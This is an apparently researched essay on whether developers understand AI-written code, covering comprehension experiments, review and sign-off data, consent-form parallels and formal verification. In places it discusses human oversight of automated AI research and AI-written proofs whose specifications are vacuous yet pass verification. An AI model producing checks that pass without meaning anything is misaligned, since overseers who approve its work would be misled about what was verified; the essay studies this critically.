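French-speaking families were larger than English-speaking ones both in Quebec and elsewhere, but smaller in the country as a whole. This is because families in both groups were smaller in Quebec, where 85.3% of French-speaking families lived but only 6.1% of English-speaking ones. The French average is therefore 0.853 × 1.80 + 0.147 × 2.14 = 1.85, close to the Quebec figure. The English average is 0.061 × 1.64 + 0.939 × 1.97 = 1.95, close to the figure for the other provinces.

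The example shows how a researcher could calculate every number correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about which families tend to be larger. It doesn't show how many researchers would make this mistake, or how confident they would be. Shiffrin and colleagues rely on their own experience to claim that even researchers with sophisticated knowledge of statistics overrate their understanding of regression. All three have seen many such cases over their long careers, but they may remember the mistakes better than the times a colleague understood the method.

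Their example of aircraft wings is different because the scientists who build the mathematical models admit that they can't fully explain them. Some experts object that fluid dynamics does explain how wings work, citing the equations that govern airflow. Shiffrin and colleagues reply that someone can have the equations without deeply understanding what they imply for turbulent air. Whoever is right, aircraft manufacturers also test their designs in wind tunnels before using them.

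## How well developers judge their understanding of AI-written code

An engineer who approves a component written by a coding agent may wrongly think she understands it, or she may know she doesn't and approve it anyway. Since late 2025, several research groups have tested how well people understand code that an AI system helped them produce. Two of the groups also collected self-ratings and compared them with the test results.

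### Faults planted in people's own programs

Oertel and colleagues recruited students, academic staff and professional developers for their experiment on planted faults. Each of the 35 participants programmed one task by hand and another with a chat assistant, and read the description of a third without programming it. All three were small Java tasks, such as calculating invoices or converting percentages into grades. Both programs had to pass the researchers' tests. Participants didn't know that a comprehension test would follow, so they had no special reason to study the code.

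They then looked for four planted faults in each of their own programs and five in a program they had never seen, written for the third task.

| | Written by hand | Written with the assistant | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Share of marked places that had no fault | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |
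| Share of found faults that people spotted from memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | – |

Participants did much better on the assisted code than on unseen code, so they evidently learned something from prompting the assistant and checking its answers. They did better still on code they had written by hand, but partly because they remembered it. Someone who remembers typing a plus sign will notice a minus sign in its place, even if she can't explain why the program adds the two numbers.

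The assistant cut the average programming time from nearly 25 minutes to about 14 and a half. With it, participants spent half a minute longer looking for faults but missed more of them.

Before the search for faults, 33 of the participants rated how well they understood each of their two programs, from 1 to 5. The table shows how many people chose each rating.

| Program | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
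| Written by hand | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 24 |
| Written with the assistant | 1 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 17 |

Eighteen people gave both programs the same rating, 12 rated their handwritten program higher, and 3 rated the assisted one higher. Many of the 18 may have understood both programs equally well, since participants found only 8.5 percentage points more of the faults in handwritten code. With four faults per program, that is about one extra fault for every three people. The scale also left little room to express a small difference, because most people gave their handwritten program a 5.

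The ratings did carry some information. Each extra point went with 19.6% less time per fault, so if people who chose 4 needed 50 seconds to find each fault, those who chose 5 would need about 40. The analysis controlled for which program people had written by hand, so the relation doesn't arise merely because people rated handwritten code higher and also knew it better. But the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 35%.

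Time per fault, the total time spent looking divided by the number of faults found, is also an incomplete measure of how well someone can review code. Someone who finds two of four faults in one minute and then stops averages 30 seconds per fault, while someone who finds all four in 2 minutes and 40 seconds averages 40. The first person scores better despite missing half of the faults. Oertel and colleagues compared the ratings only with this measure, so we don't know whether people with higher ratings missed fewer faults. An engineer reviewing a payment component should care more about missing faults than about speed.

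Participants also rated their general programming skill from 1 to 5, and this predicted time per fault better than their ratings of how well they understood the particular program. In the same analysis, each additional point of self-rated skill was associated with 34% less time per fault. The ratings of understanding still added some information beyond general skill, but less than a manager might hope.

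In interviews, ten participants said they had checked the assistant's code only superficially. One described this as "tests pass, zap, done". Everyone agreed that they generally understand AI-generated code less well than their own, but the researchers had told them the study's purpose before asking, which may have encouraged this answer.

### Students questioned about a game they had built

In the *(Im)Paired Programming* experiment, 54 computer science students built a browser game similar to tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Half of them used a coding agent that edited their files directly. The other half used a chatbot that gave only short, generic code examples, so they had to write the program or adapt the examples themselves. No group worked without AI.

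The students then answered 12 questions about their own code, three of each type. They couldn't look at the code, apart from short snippets in some questions. A language model tailored the questions to each student's program, and the researchers checked samples of them for accuracy.

| What the question asked | Agent users' score | Chatbot users' score |
|---|---|---|
| Which names of functions and page elements appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
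| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this snippet were different? | 74% | 75% |

Averaged across the four question types, agent users scored about 67% and chatbot users about 84%. Most of this large gap comes from questions about memory and function. Guessing would give 50% on the choice between two snippets, so agent users barely recognized their own code. But the two snippets did the same thing, and a person can understand how code works without remembering which of two equivalent versions she used.

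The questions about changes come closest to testing mechanistic understanding. For one, students had to predict what would happen if the status line were renamed in the page but the script still looked for the old name (it would never update). Agent users did as well as chatbot users on these questions. The researchers suggest that the questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still understand how their website behaves. Students could also work out some of the answers from the snippet on the screen and general knowledge of web programming. The experiment is therefore good evidence that agent users remembered less of their code and knew less about what its parts were for, but weak evidence about whether they understood the mechanism less well.

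Next, the students had 20 minutes to add features such as a reset button, with help only from the chatbot. The two groups did about equally well. The researchers' analysis suggests that two opposite effects nearly cancelled out. Agent users started with programs that met more of the original requirements, which was associated with extension scores about 18 percentage points higher. Their poorer comprehension was associated with scores about 20 points lower. If this is right, agent users can extend a program about as well as others despite understanding it less, because they start with a better program.

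Agent users also differed in how they handled the agent's edits. They could accept each changed file separately, accept all files at once, or change and reject edits by hand. If they sent another prompt without doing any of these, the edits were accepted automatically. Some students handled edits in several of these ways and appear in more than one row.

| How students handled edits | Students | Comprehension score | Earlier quiz on web programming |
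|---|---|---|---|
| Let edits through by sending another prompt | 6 | 62% | 60% |
| Changed or rejected edits by hand | 15 | 66% | 68% |
| Accepted all files at once | 20 | 66% | 67% |
| Accepted each file separately | 7 | 78% | 71% |

Students who accepted files one at a time understood their code best, but they had known more about web programming beforehand. The pattern remained when the researchers controlled for this, though the small number of students makes the result only suggestive. Even the most careful reviewers scored below the chatbot users' average. Students could also accept a file without reading it, and those who already understood the code may have found it easier to review in pieces.

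After submitting the game, students rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that "I understand how my code works". These ratings accounted for about a third of the variation in comprehension scores (a correlation of about 0.58), compared with 24% for the confidence of people reading charts in Kaur and colleagues' survey. If ratings and scores both follow a bell curve, the student with the higher rating in a pair would also have the higher score about 70% of the time. Students' ratings of how easily they could add features accounted for about a fifth of the variation in how well they did so.

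This is better resolution than the roughly 63% people usually show when they judge how well they have understood a text. But the researchers combined both groups in this analysis. Chatbot users generally rated themselves higher and also scored higher, so some of the correlation comes from the difference between the tools. Students may have reasoned that they understood the code because they had written it, or that they didn't because the agent had. That would produce a correlation even if agent users who rated themselves higher understood no more than other agent users.

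The researchers conclude that students could generally predict their performance, but they collected ratings from 1 to 5 and never asked for a predicted score. The results therefore show resolution but don't rule out bias, even though chatbot users' average rating of 4.2 converts to 80%, close to their score of about 84%.

### Working code without an explanation

In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) observed more experienced people doing a more realistic job. Ten professional developers used a coding agent to add features to an unfamiliar 67,000-line (approximately) application for tracking golf competitions. They had up to two hours and 15 minutes for six tasks, and 136 automated tests measured how much they completed.

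After each task, the developers explained how they had approached it and how their solution worked. Three AI models graded the explanations. The grades for explaining the solution depended on whether the explanation matched the code the developer had submitted. The explanations of the first two tasks could together earn up to 14 points.

Qiao and colleagues split the developers at the median on each measure. Eight were in the same half on both. Of the other two, one passed 112 tests but got no points for understanding, and the other passed only 31 tests but got 10 points.

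The agreement among the remaining eight is less impressive than it sounds because the split separated developers with similar scores. The four in the upper halves averaged 10.8 points for understanding, and the four in the lower halves averaged 8.5. For performance, one developer fell just above the line with 67 tests, and another fell just below it with 65. The AI graders mostly agreed with one another, but their grades could still have been wrong.

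Still, the two exceptions show that a developer can do well on either the tests or the explanation without doing well on the other. The developer with 112 passed tests had asked the agent to verify its own work in about 30% of prompts. This developer also knew they didn't understand the result, and said, "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files."

*Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), an earlier study of people using GitHub Copilot on existing code, describes a similar case. One participant passed all 13 tests but scored 5 out of 13 for comprehension, and said Copilot had helped with understanding "just a little bit, not much". Neither study measured how accurately its participants judged their own understanding in general, but these two people recognized that they had finished a job without understanding much of it.

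In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied what people learn while they work by having 52 programmers complete two short tasks with a Python library none of them had used. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. All 52 then took a quiz on the library without AI help.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or about 15% of the available marks. The gap was widest on debugging questions. Programmers without the assistant encountered a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and had to resolve them on their own. This may have taught them how the library fails, which is useful when checking someone else's code.

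People in the AI group also reported learning less, and some said they felt "lazy" or had gaps in their understanding. These reports fit their lower scores but are weak evidence of good self-judgment, because people gave them just after taking a quiz that showed them what they didn't know. An engineer approving a component usually has to judge her understanding before anything has tested it. The quiz also covered the library rather than the programs people had just produced, so someone could fail a question and still know how her own program worked.

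Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four programmers who handed over all of the coding averaged 39%. Two others also let the assistant write the code but then asked it questions until they understood the result, and they averaged 86%. These groups are too small to show that the questions caused the difference, but they suggest that knowing whether AI wrote the code probably isn't enough to tell how well a person understands it.

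### Some resolution, but little evidence about bias

Oertel and colleagues and *(Im)Paired Programming* both found that self-ratings contain some information about who understands their code better. Their agreement is more convincing because one tested understanding with planted faults and the other with questions. A manager with no other information should therefore prefer an engineer who rates her understanding as 5 to one who rates it as 3.

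The evidence is less encouraging when people judge particular pieces of code. Kaufman and Murali found no significant relation between programmers' confidence and whether they had judged an AI-written check correctly. In one example, a function returns the elements two lists have in common, without duplicates. An incorrect check for this function worked on many lists but failed if the first list contained a duplicate. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns a single 1, but the check requires two. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this check recognized that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw a correct check for the same function recognized that it was right.

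Written explanations could make programmers worse at judging their own understanding. A comment that left out part of what a check required raised average confidence to 4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.99 with no comment. Programmers who saw these comments were also less accurate than those who saw complete ones.

These findings are compatible because rating one's understanding of a whole program differs from being confident about one line of it. An engineer might correctly say that she understands the payment component less well than her colleague does, because she has spent less time on it or let the agent write more of it. But she can't tell from this which of the component's checks she has misread. Self-ratings could therefore help a manager choose a reviewer but do little to help the reviewer decide which code to recheck.

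Bias is harder to assess because none of the studies of AI-written code described here asked developers to predict their scores. We can't tell from them whether developers overestimate or underestimate their understanding, or by how much. Participants often said that they understood AI-written code less well than handwritten code, which suggests that they knew the direction of the difference, but they could still have misjudged its size. For example, if an engineer's score falls from 80% to 40% when she uses an agent, and she expected 70%, she was right to expect a drop but overestimated her score by 30 points.

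Outside programming, studies of how well people predict their own scores have produced conflicting results. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 participants predicted their scores on a six-point final test. Those who had used an AI assistant underestimated themselves by about half a point on average, and those who had worked without AI by almost a full point. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Participants' confidence also showed fair resolution, meaning that it tended to be higher for questions they got right than for those they got wrong, whether or not they had used AI.

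By contrast, *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes research by Fernandes and colleagues in which people did about 3 points better with AI help but overestimated their performance by about 4. The findings may disagree because a score earned with AI help depends on the quality of the AI system's answers as well as on what the person knows. Someone who trusts the system too much will expect too high a score, even if she judges her own knowledge accurately. An engineer faces a similar problem if she rates her understanding of a component partly by how well it seems to work.

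Asking people about concrete tasks can make their claims directly comparable with their results. Sharma, Ayinampudi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Student Self-Assessment against Viva-Demonstrated Mastery*, examined the records of 203 students who reported which of 60 programming tasks they had mastered. A teaching assistant then ran each student's code and asked a question about it. Students eventually passed this check for 98.1% of the tasks they had reported mastering.

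This almost perfect figure may overstate students' self-knowledge, because they could try again as often as they liked and the records include only the final outcome. A student who failed four times before passing counts as having been right all along. The assistants never examined tasks that students hadn't reported, so Sharma and colleagues couldn't detect students who underestimated themselves. Students also knew that someone would question them, which gave them a reason to study the code before making a claim. The course took place in 2023, before coding agents were common.

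There were few unsupported claims, and a small number of students made most of them, mainly about the hardest tasks. A high average accuracy could therefore mislead an engineer working on the most difficult part of a system, where a mistaken claim may also do the most damage.

### Misjudging speed is a different mistake

The best-known misjudgment by developers who use AI concerns how fast they work. In 2025, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, reported an experiment in which experienced developers working on their own software projects believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. In 2026, METR announced that it was changing the design of its productivity experiments and, as *(Im)Paired Programming* notes, acknowledged flaws such as selection bias. Selection bias would arise, for example, if the developers who gain most from AI refused to join an experiment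 that sometimes forbids it.

The 2025 experiment tested AI tools from early that year, so it is a poor guide to whether AI slows developers down today. In *Epistemological Debt*, Ginac (2026) cites it for the narrower point that engineers don't reliably notice how AI affects their work. Ginac adds that the finding is about calibration, not knowledge of a system.

A developer needs different evidence to judge whether AI saved her time than to judge whether she understands the code it wrote. To estimate the time saved, she has to imagine how long the same job would have taken without AI, which she never gets to see. She can test her understanding by predicting what the code will do and then running it. How accurately she estimates the time saved therefore doesn't show how well she understands the code.

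### Students, small programs and larger systems

The experiments that collected self-ratings used programs small enough to finish in an hour. Someone who has just written a single method can keep nearly all of it in mind and may easily notice what she doesn't understand. In a large system, she may overlook a part without knowing it exists. Several participants in Oertel and colleagues' experiment said they expected the difference between handwritten and generated code to grow with task size.

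Many of the participants were also students, who might judge themselves differently from professionals. But little evidence so far suggests that experience alone improves people's understanding of AI-written code. In Oertel and colleagues' main analysis, each additional year of professional experience was associated with about 5% more time per fault, after controlling for self-rated skill. Kaufman and Murali, two thirds of whose participants were professional developers, found no evidence that experience improved their accuracy. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, which also observed 14 developers at work, comprehension depended on who had written the code and whether it followed the team's conventions, not on seniority. None of these studies tested whether experienced developers are better at judging how much they understand.

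Qiao and colleagues used the application closest in size to a real system, but their agent added features to existing code. When an agent builds most of a system, engineers may have no familiar older part to start from. An experiment on such a system would need to collect predictions from its engineers, test the engineers on how the parts work together, and repeat both steps as the code changes.

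Most of the evidence from working developers is so far self-reported. In the survey for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, 93.1% agreed that an AI system had solved a problem for them in a way they couldn't afterwards explain. Nearly all of them had therefore noticed a gap in their understanding at least once, but this figure doesn't measure how often it happened or how much of their code they fail to understand. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) found developers who knowingly put off understanding agent-written code because the agent produced it faster than they could review it. Some gave the bugs back to the agent to diagnose and relied on tests to check the repairs.

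These developers may have been candid because admitting ignorance to a researcher has no consequences, though it might at work. Practitioners in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) suggested measuring how well team members understand a feature, but one insisted that nobody should track or report individual scores. Ratings that could affect an engineer's career would probably be less candid, and so less informative, than those in the experiments.

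Large systems also change after people have learned how they work. Ginac illustrates this with an invented engineer who designed the retry logic for a payment service three years ago and still knows it better than anyone. Her design gives each payment a unique key so the service can recognize and ignore repeated requests. Over six months, she approves a series of AI-generated changes that all pass their tests. One of them moves the step that creates the key, so each retry gets a new key and looks like a new payment. When customers complain about double charges, she goes straight to the check she designed and finds that it still works.

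Her understanding was accurate when she finished the design, and her confidence became misplaced only because the system has since changed. Ginac has not tested this hypothesis, and the experiments with small programs couldn't have detected the problem because they tested people on the same day they produced the code. If the problem is common, the engineer whom colleagues have most reason to trust could be confidently wrong about the parts that an agent has changed.

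## What a sign-off says about understanding

A sign-off is a recorded approval in which a person accepts responsibility for a piece of work. When the engineer at the online shop approves the payment component, the record shows her name, the time and the word "approved". Her manager may conclude from this that she understands the component, while a colleague who knows how busy she was that afternoon may conclude only that the tests passed.

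### Four things an approval can mean

| What she may mean | What would prove her wrong |
|---|---|
| I read the code | She never opened some of the files |
| I understand it | She does badly on a comprehension test |
| I saw it pass its tests | She never looked at the results |
| I accept responsibility for it | Nothing, because approving it makes her responsible |

An engineer who signs off on code may mean that she saw the tests pass, read the code, understands it, or accepts responsibility for it. She may have seen the tests pass without reading the code, or read it all and still not understand it. By signing, she only reports the first three, but she becomes responsible whether or not she understands the code. A company can therefore have a good reason to require sign-offs, such as knowing whom to call at night, even if they are useless as evidence of understanding.

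Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, call approval of AI-written output without comprehension "meaningless". They are referring to the kind of approval that a group of scientists called for at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in 2024, when they agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. That approval is supposed to be a check on the AI system, and a person who doesn't understand the work can't provide that check. For other purposes "meaningless" is too strong, since the signature still establishes who is accountable for the work.

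The difference matters at AI companies, where a growing share of the work needs only approval. Bodkin and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for August 2026, according to which its AI model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development. "Leads" here means that a person supervises the work, corrects its course and approves the results. Bodkin and colleagues point out that someone could do all of this without understanding the work.

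### The case against trusting sign-offs

One argument for distrusting sign-offs is based on research on self-ratings. An engineer who approves a component is in effect rating her understanding of it as good enough, and people tend to overrate their understanding of mechanisms. She has more reason to overrate hers when an AI system built the component, because the system supplies a fluent summary and seems to hold any knowledge she lacks. She also approves under time pressure, with colleagues waiting for her to say yes. By this argument, her approval should be even less reliable than the self-ratings psychologists collect in a laboratory.

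This argument holds only if she considered whether she understood the component, and she can approve it without doing so. If she considered only whether the tests had passed, she wasn't rating her understanding, so her approval can't be an inflated rating of it.

Even when an approval includes a self-rating, it reduces the rating to yes or no. The three engineers on the payments team expected test scores of 70 to 90, which were far too high but ranked the engineers correctly. If each engineer approves any component on which she expects to score at least 70, all three will approve this one, and the record won't show who understands it best. This weakens the most natural reply to the argument, that developers' ratings tracked their measured comprehension in two 2026 experiments. Those experiments support asking engineers for ratings on a scale, but they give little reason to trust approvals.

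There is good evidence that people overrate their understanding of how some everyday things work, but not that engineers overrate their understanding of their own systems. In Krüger and Hebig's interviews, developers' initial self-ratings were above their scores about as often as below them. The studies of AI-written code have not measured whether people tend to overrate or underrate their understanding of it.

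Some evidence supports the argument's premise that fluent explanations and borrowed knowledge raise people's ratings of their own understanding. But some developers know that they don't understand the code an agent wrote for them, like one in the study by Qiao and colleagues. If that developer had approved the code for release, the only people misled would have been those who took the approval as a sign of understanding, since the developer had no illusion of understanding the code.

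A reviewer may also miss a fault in a system she understands well because she isn't paying attention. Ginac suggests asking her to check again to tell inattention from a lack of understanding. If she finds the fault, she wasn't paying attention the first time. If she still can't find it, she lacks up-to-date knowledge of the system, and reminding her to be careful won't help.

Incentives can also work in either direction. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and were less inclined to defer to automation. Having to sign her name might make the engineer read more carefully, if she has time and expects someone to hold her accountable for it.

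So the argument is weaker than it looks as a claim about overconfidence. The better reason to doubt sign-offs is that they reduce several claims to a single yes or no.

### What reviewers do before approving

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which other people can review before it becomes part of the product. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed each month.

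| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Among the pull requests that a person reviewed, the share with a written comment fell from about 44% to 31%, and the rest were approved without comment.

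The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while her silent approvals roughly doubled. It would be surprising if she had read the additional code just as carefully and found no more to comment on. Still, a reviewer may study a change for an hour and find nothing to criticize, so a silent approval doesn't prove that nobody read the code.

Reviewers don't seem to have neglected AI-written changes in particular. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for their size. Those the company had labelled AI-written received about 9% more human comments than the others and were just as likely to have a human reviewer. The problem was more likely that people had too much to review. By the end, about 90% of pull requests carried the AI label anyway, and the company had begun to approve some of them automatically.

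This was one company with unusually generous access to AI tools, but there are similar signs elsewhere. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, 79% of the accepted pull requests that people had made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors who owned little of the code had such changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, even though newcomers are less likely to know what a change could break. Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code had grown while the number of human review comments per line had fallen.

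*Agentic Code Review* quotes a 31.3% rise in pull requests merged without any review. This figure is harder to interpret because it comes from companies that sell tools to software teams, and it is given without a starting rate. The share of pull requests merged without review could have risen from 10% to 13%, or from 60% to 79%.

All these studies count visible signs of review, such as approvals and comments. None measures how much of the code the reviewers read or tests whether they understood it. Some people say they read less. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

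### What a stable revert rate leaves out

A manager might reply that the thinner reviews did no harm. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo changes already made to the product, fell slightly. Engineers who submitted AI-written changes were also no more likely to follow them within two weeks with a bug fix than with a new feature.

He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn against reading more into it. Part of the reason is that reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4 while all pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8. If a team used to make 100 changes a month, including five reverts, it would now make 180, including seven. The share of reverts would fall from 5% to 3.9% even though the team was undoing more work. The revert count also leaves out faults that nobody has noticed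 yet and code that works today but will be difficult to change.

Before anyone can revert a change, someone has to notice that something is wrong, trace it to that change, and decide to undo it rather than patch it. Tracing a fault requires understanding the code, so a team that understood its code poorly might revert fewer changes because it couldn't tell which one to undo.

Even a perfect measure of quality would not measure understanding, because a coding agent can write correct code that nobody on the team understands. Ginac predicts that organizations that rely heavily on AI will take longer to diagnose failures outside their engineers' current knowledge, while the number of defects stays the same. If so, a company could track its revert rate for years and see nothing unusual. To detect the problem, it would need to record how long engineers take to find the cause of a failure. Ginac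 proposes such a study, but nobody has run it.

### Signed consent forms

Medical researchers have tested people's understanding shortly after they signed something, which is evidence that software engineering lacks. In *Informed Consent — Why Are Its Goals Imperfectly Realized?* (1980), Cassileth and colleagues tested 200 cancer patients within a day of their signing consent forms for chemotherapy, surgery or radiation therapy. Only 60% understood the purpose and nature of the procedure, and only 55% could name even one major risk. Yet most considered the forms comprehensible.

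Only 40% of the patients said they had read the form carefully, and those who reported reading it more carefully remembered more. Doctors could therefore have better judged how much a patient remembered by asking how carefully the patient had read the form than by checking for a signature, since all 200 had signed.

The result has appeared in more than one hospital and decade. Tam and colleagues (2015) combined 103 studies of people who had agreed to take part in clinical trials. Participants were least likely to understand that chance decided which treatment they received (about 52% did) and most likely to understand that they were free to withdraw (about 76%).

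Consent forms are an imperfect analogy for code approvals. Most patients have no medical training, may be frightened, and sign to permit something that a doctor already understands. An engineer has relevant training and signs to assure other people that the work is sound. She can also reopen the code later, whereas the patients Cassileth and colleagues tested had to answer from memory. Engineers should therefore understand what they sign better than patients do. But a patient who misunderstands her treatment still has a doctor who knows what it involves, and there may be nobody who understands a component that an agent wrote.

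The comparison shows that almost half of the people who sign a document may be unable to state an important part of its contents, even when the document exists to inform them. Some clinicians therefore ask patients to explain the plan in their own words. The comparison can't show what percentage of engineers understand what they approve.

### What AI developers ask their staff

AI developers publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks, and some of these cards use staff opinion as evidence. For the system card of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether the model could do the job of an entry-level researcher. The model did so well on most of the automated tests that these tests could no longer settle the question, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Asked whether better tools could enable the model to replace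 such a researcher within three months, all 16 said no. Employees' estimates of how much the model had raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%.

Both questions are about the model, not about how well employees understood the work it had done for them, so neither result shows that staff understand what they approve. The survey may be reasonable evidence about the first question, since the employees use the model every day. There is more reason to doubt the productivity estimates, because the developers in METR's 2025 experiment misjudged even whether AI had sped them up.

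Anthropic and OpenAI have also published figures on how far AI has automated their research. Bodkin and colleagues say these cover productivity, the use of coding agents, and how often people have to intervene in an agent's work, but not staff understanding. They consider the intervention rate the closest substitute, but it is not a very close one, because an engineer may intervene after reading the code and finding a mistake, or just because the program crashed.

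The reports include some candid remarks, such as one Anthropic employee's description of days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". That is one person's experience, and a survey could show how common it is.

### Whether proofs can replace understanding

Perhaps engineers don't need to understand AI-written code if there is better evidence that it works. *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works* (2026) recommends that every change come with evidence from automated tests and manual checks, and that people review it for risk, intent and accountability. Reviewers who approved a change on this basis would be making a more modest and more honest claim, but tests cover only the cases someone thought to try.

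In formal verification, an engineer or an AI system writes a specification, which states precisely what the code must do, and then a mathematical proof that the code satisfies it for every permitted input. A program called a proof checker confirms that each step is valid. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that AI will make this practical for ordinary software. Proving one small operating system kernel correct took 20 person-years, or about half a working day for each line of code. A language model can write proofs much faster, and mistakes in the proofs do no harm because the checker rejects them. Kleppmann expects that people will eventually stop looking at AI-generated code, just as they don't look at the machine code that a compiler produces.

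Part of this prediction has come true. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years. The proofs are 180 million lines long according to Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, and a billion according to Keles (2026), *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. People could not read proofs of either length and do not need to.

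EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 small test programs built from the libraries. For any input under 64 megabytes, each program will exit normally, without crashing or misusing memory, provided that the real computer behaves like the one in the mathematical model. This guarantee is valuable but narrow, since an image library could satisfy it and still turn every picture upside down. For this property, though, a proof is much better evidence than a sign-off, because no reviewer, however well she understood the code, could rule out a crash on every possible input by reading it.

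The hard part is choosing the property. In Ginac's example of the payment service, the engineer could specify that the service never makes two charges with the same key, and an agent could prove it. The proof would still be valid after the change that gives every retry a new key, but customers would pay twice. She wanted each purchase to produce at most one charge, and she would have to understand how keys relate to purchases to notice that she had specified something else.

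Specifications written by language models can be emptier than this. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier group's method with a recent Claude model on a set of short programming problems. The programs were in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, which accepted 99.1% of them. In Dafny, an "ensures" clause states what must be true of a program's result. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no ensures clause, so the verifier had checked such things as whether the program would finish, but not whether its answers were right. Only 1.9% had a clause that referred to a definition in the specification.

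Vempaty and colleagues object to reporting "verified" as a single number. They don't blame the earlier method, which was never meant to produce clauses that refer to a separate definition, and they note that a clause can be meaningful without doing so. They also built a system that required every program to have a clause tied to its specification, but between 11% and 15% of those programs still failed hidden tests. In an invented example of how this can happen, a program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification allows any result that isn't negative. Given 5, 3 and 7, the program returns 0, and the verifier accepts it.

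A proof may also be about the wrong thing. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how the database Etcd keeps its copies in agreement. Claude produced more or less the model from the original paper on the algorithm. The model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that verification needs experts, but the example is easy to follow without taking their word for it. An engineer who studied that model closely would understand the algorithm and might mistakenly believe that she also understood Etcd.

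Some properties are also hard to state formally. Wayne (2026), who teaches one of the languages used for such models, points out in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that you need to have a property before you can verify it.

Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, disagrees with Kleppmann and argues that people can't be responsible for what they don't understand. This is doubtful as a claim about blame, since the shop has to refund its customers whether or not anyone there understood the payment component. It is more convincing as a claim about ability, because someone has to work out what went wrong when the software fails. Ewerlöf accepts that people needn't read the code of a personal tool, a prototype or a throwaway script, where failure does little harm. But he thinks engineers should spend more time understanding code the more people its failure would affect and the harder that failure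 would be to notice and contain.

Kleppmann could answer that an agent can do the repairs too, with a proof checker to confirm each one. That would work for many faults in the code, but not for the double charges, because the code satisfies its specification and the checker would find no error. Someone has to see that the specification is wrong, and Kleppmann agrees that reading and writing specifications takes expertise and careful thought.

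Formal verification reduces how much an engineer has to understand before she signs off, perhaps from thousands of lines of code to a page of specification and the assumptions behind it. It doesn't ensure that she understands the page. She can read the name of a property, such as "no_double_charge", and assume she knows what the property guarantees, just as easily as she can with a function named "charge_once".

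## Ways of asking that reveal what someone understands

A manager who wants more than a signature can ask the engineer to explain the payment component, answer questions about it or repair it. This can help the engineer judge her own understanding, so that she knows when to keep reading, and can show the manager how well she understands the component without relying on her own account. A method can achieve one of these aims without the other. If the engineer writes an explanation that nobody reads, she might correct her self-rating, but the manager would learn nothing. The manager might learn a lot from a test whose results the engineer never sees, but it might leave her as overconfident as before.

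### Helping people correct their own ratings

The easiest method is to ask directly how something works. People can mistake "Do you understand it?" for a question about what a component does. They are less likely to misread "How well could you explain, step by step, how this component avoids charging a customer twice?" In Silk-Eglit and Kurtz's experiment, asking about the mechanism made the later drop in people's ratings of their understanding smaller, though nobody checked whether the ratings had become more accurate.

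Other methods take more effort because people have to produce something before they rate themselves again. Muntwiler and Eppler's *Improving decision making through visual knowledge calibration* (2023) compared written explanations with sketches. The 78 participants were 59 experienced managers and 19 professionals studying for business degrees, with 15 years of work experience on average. Participants first rated how well they understood seven digital technologies, including artificial intelligence and 5G. Half then explained blockchain, augmented reality and the internet of things in writing, while the other half sketched their explanations, and everyone rated all seven technologies again. Finally, they answered a diagnostic question about each of the three technologies they had explained, such as what makes a cryptocurrency work, and gave a third set of ratings.

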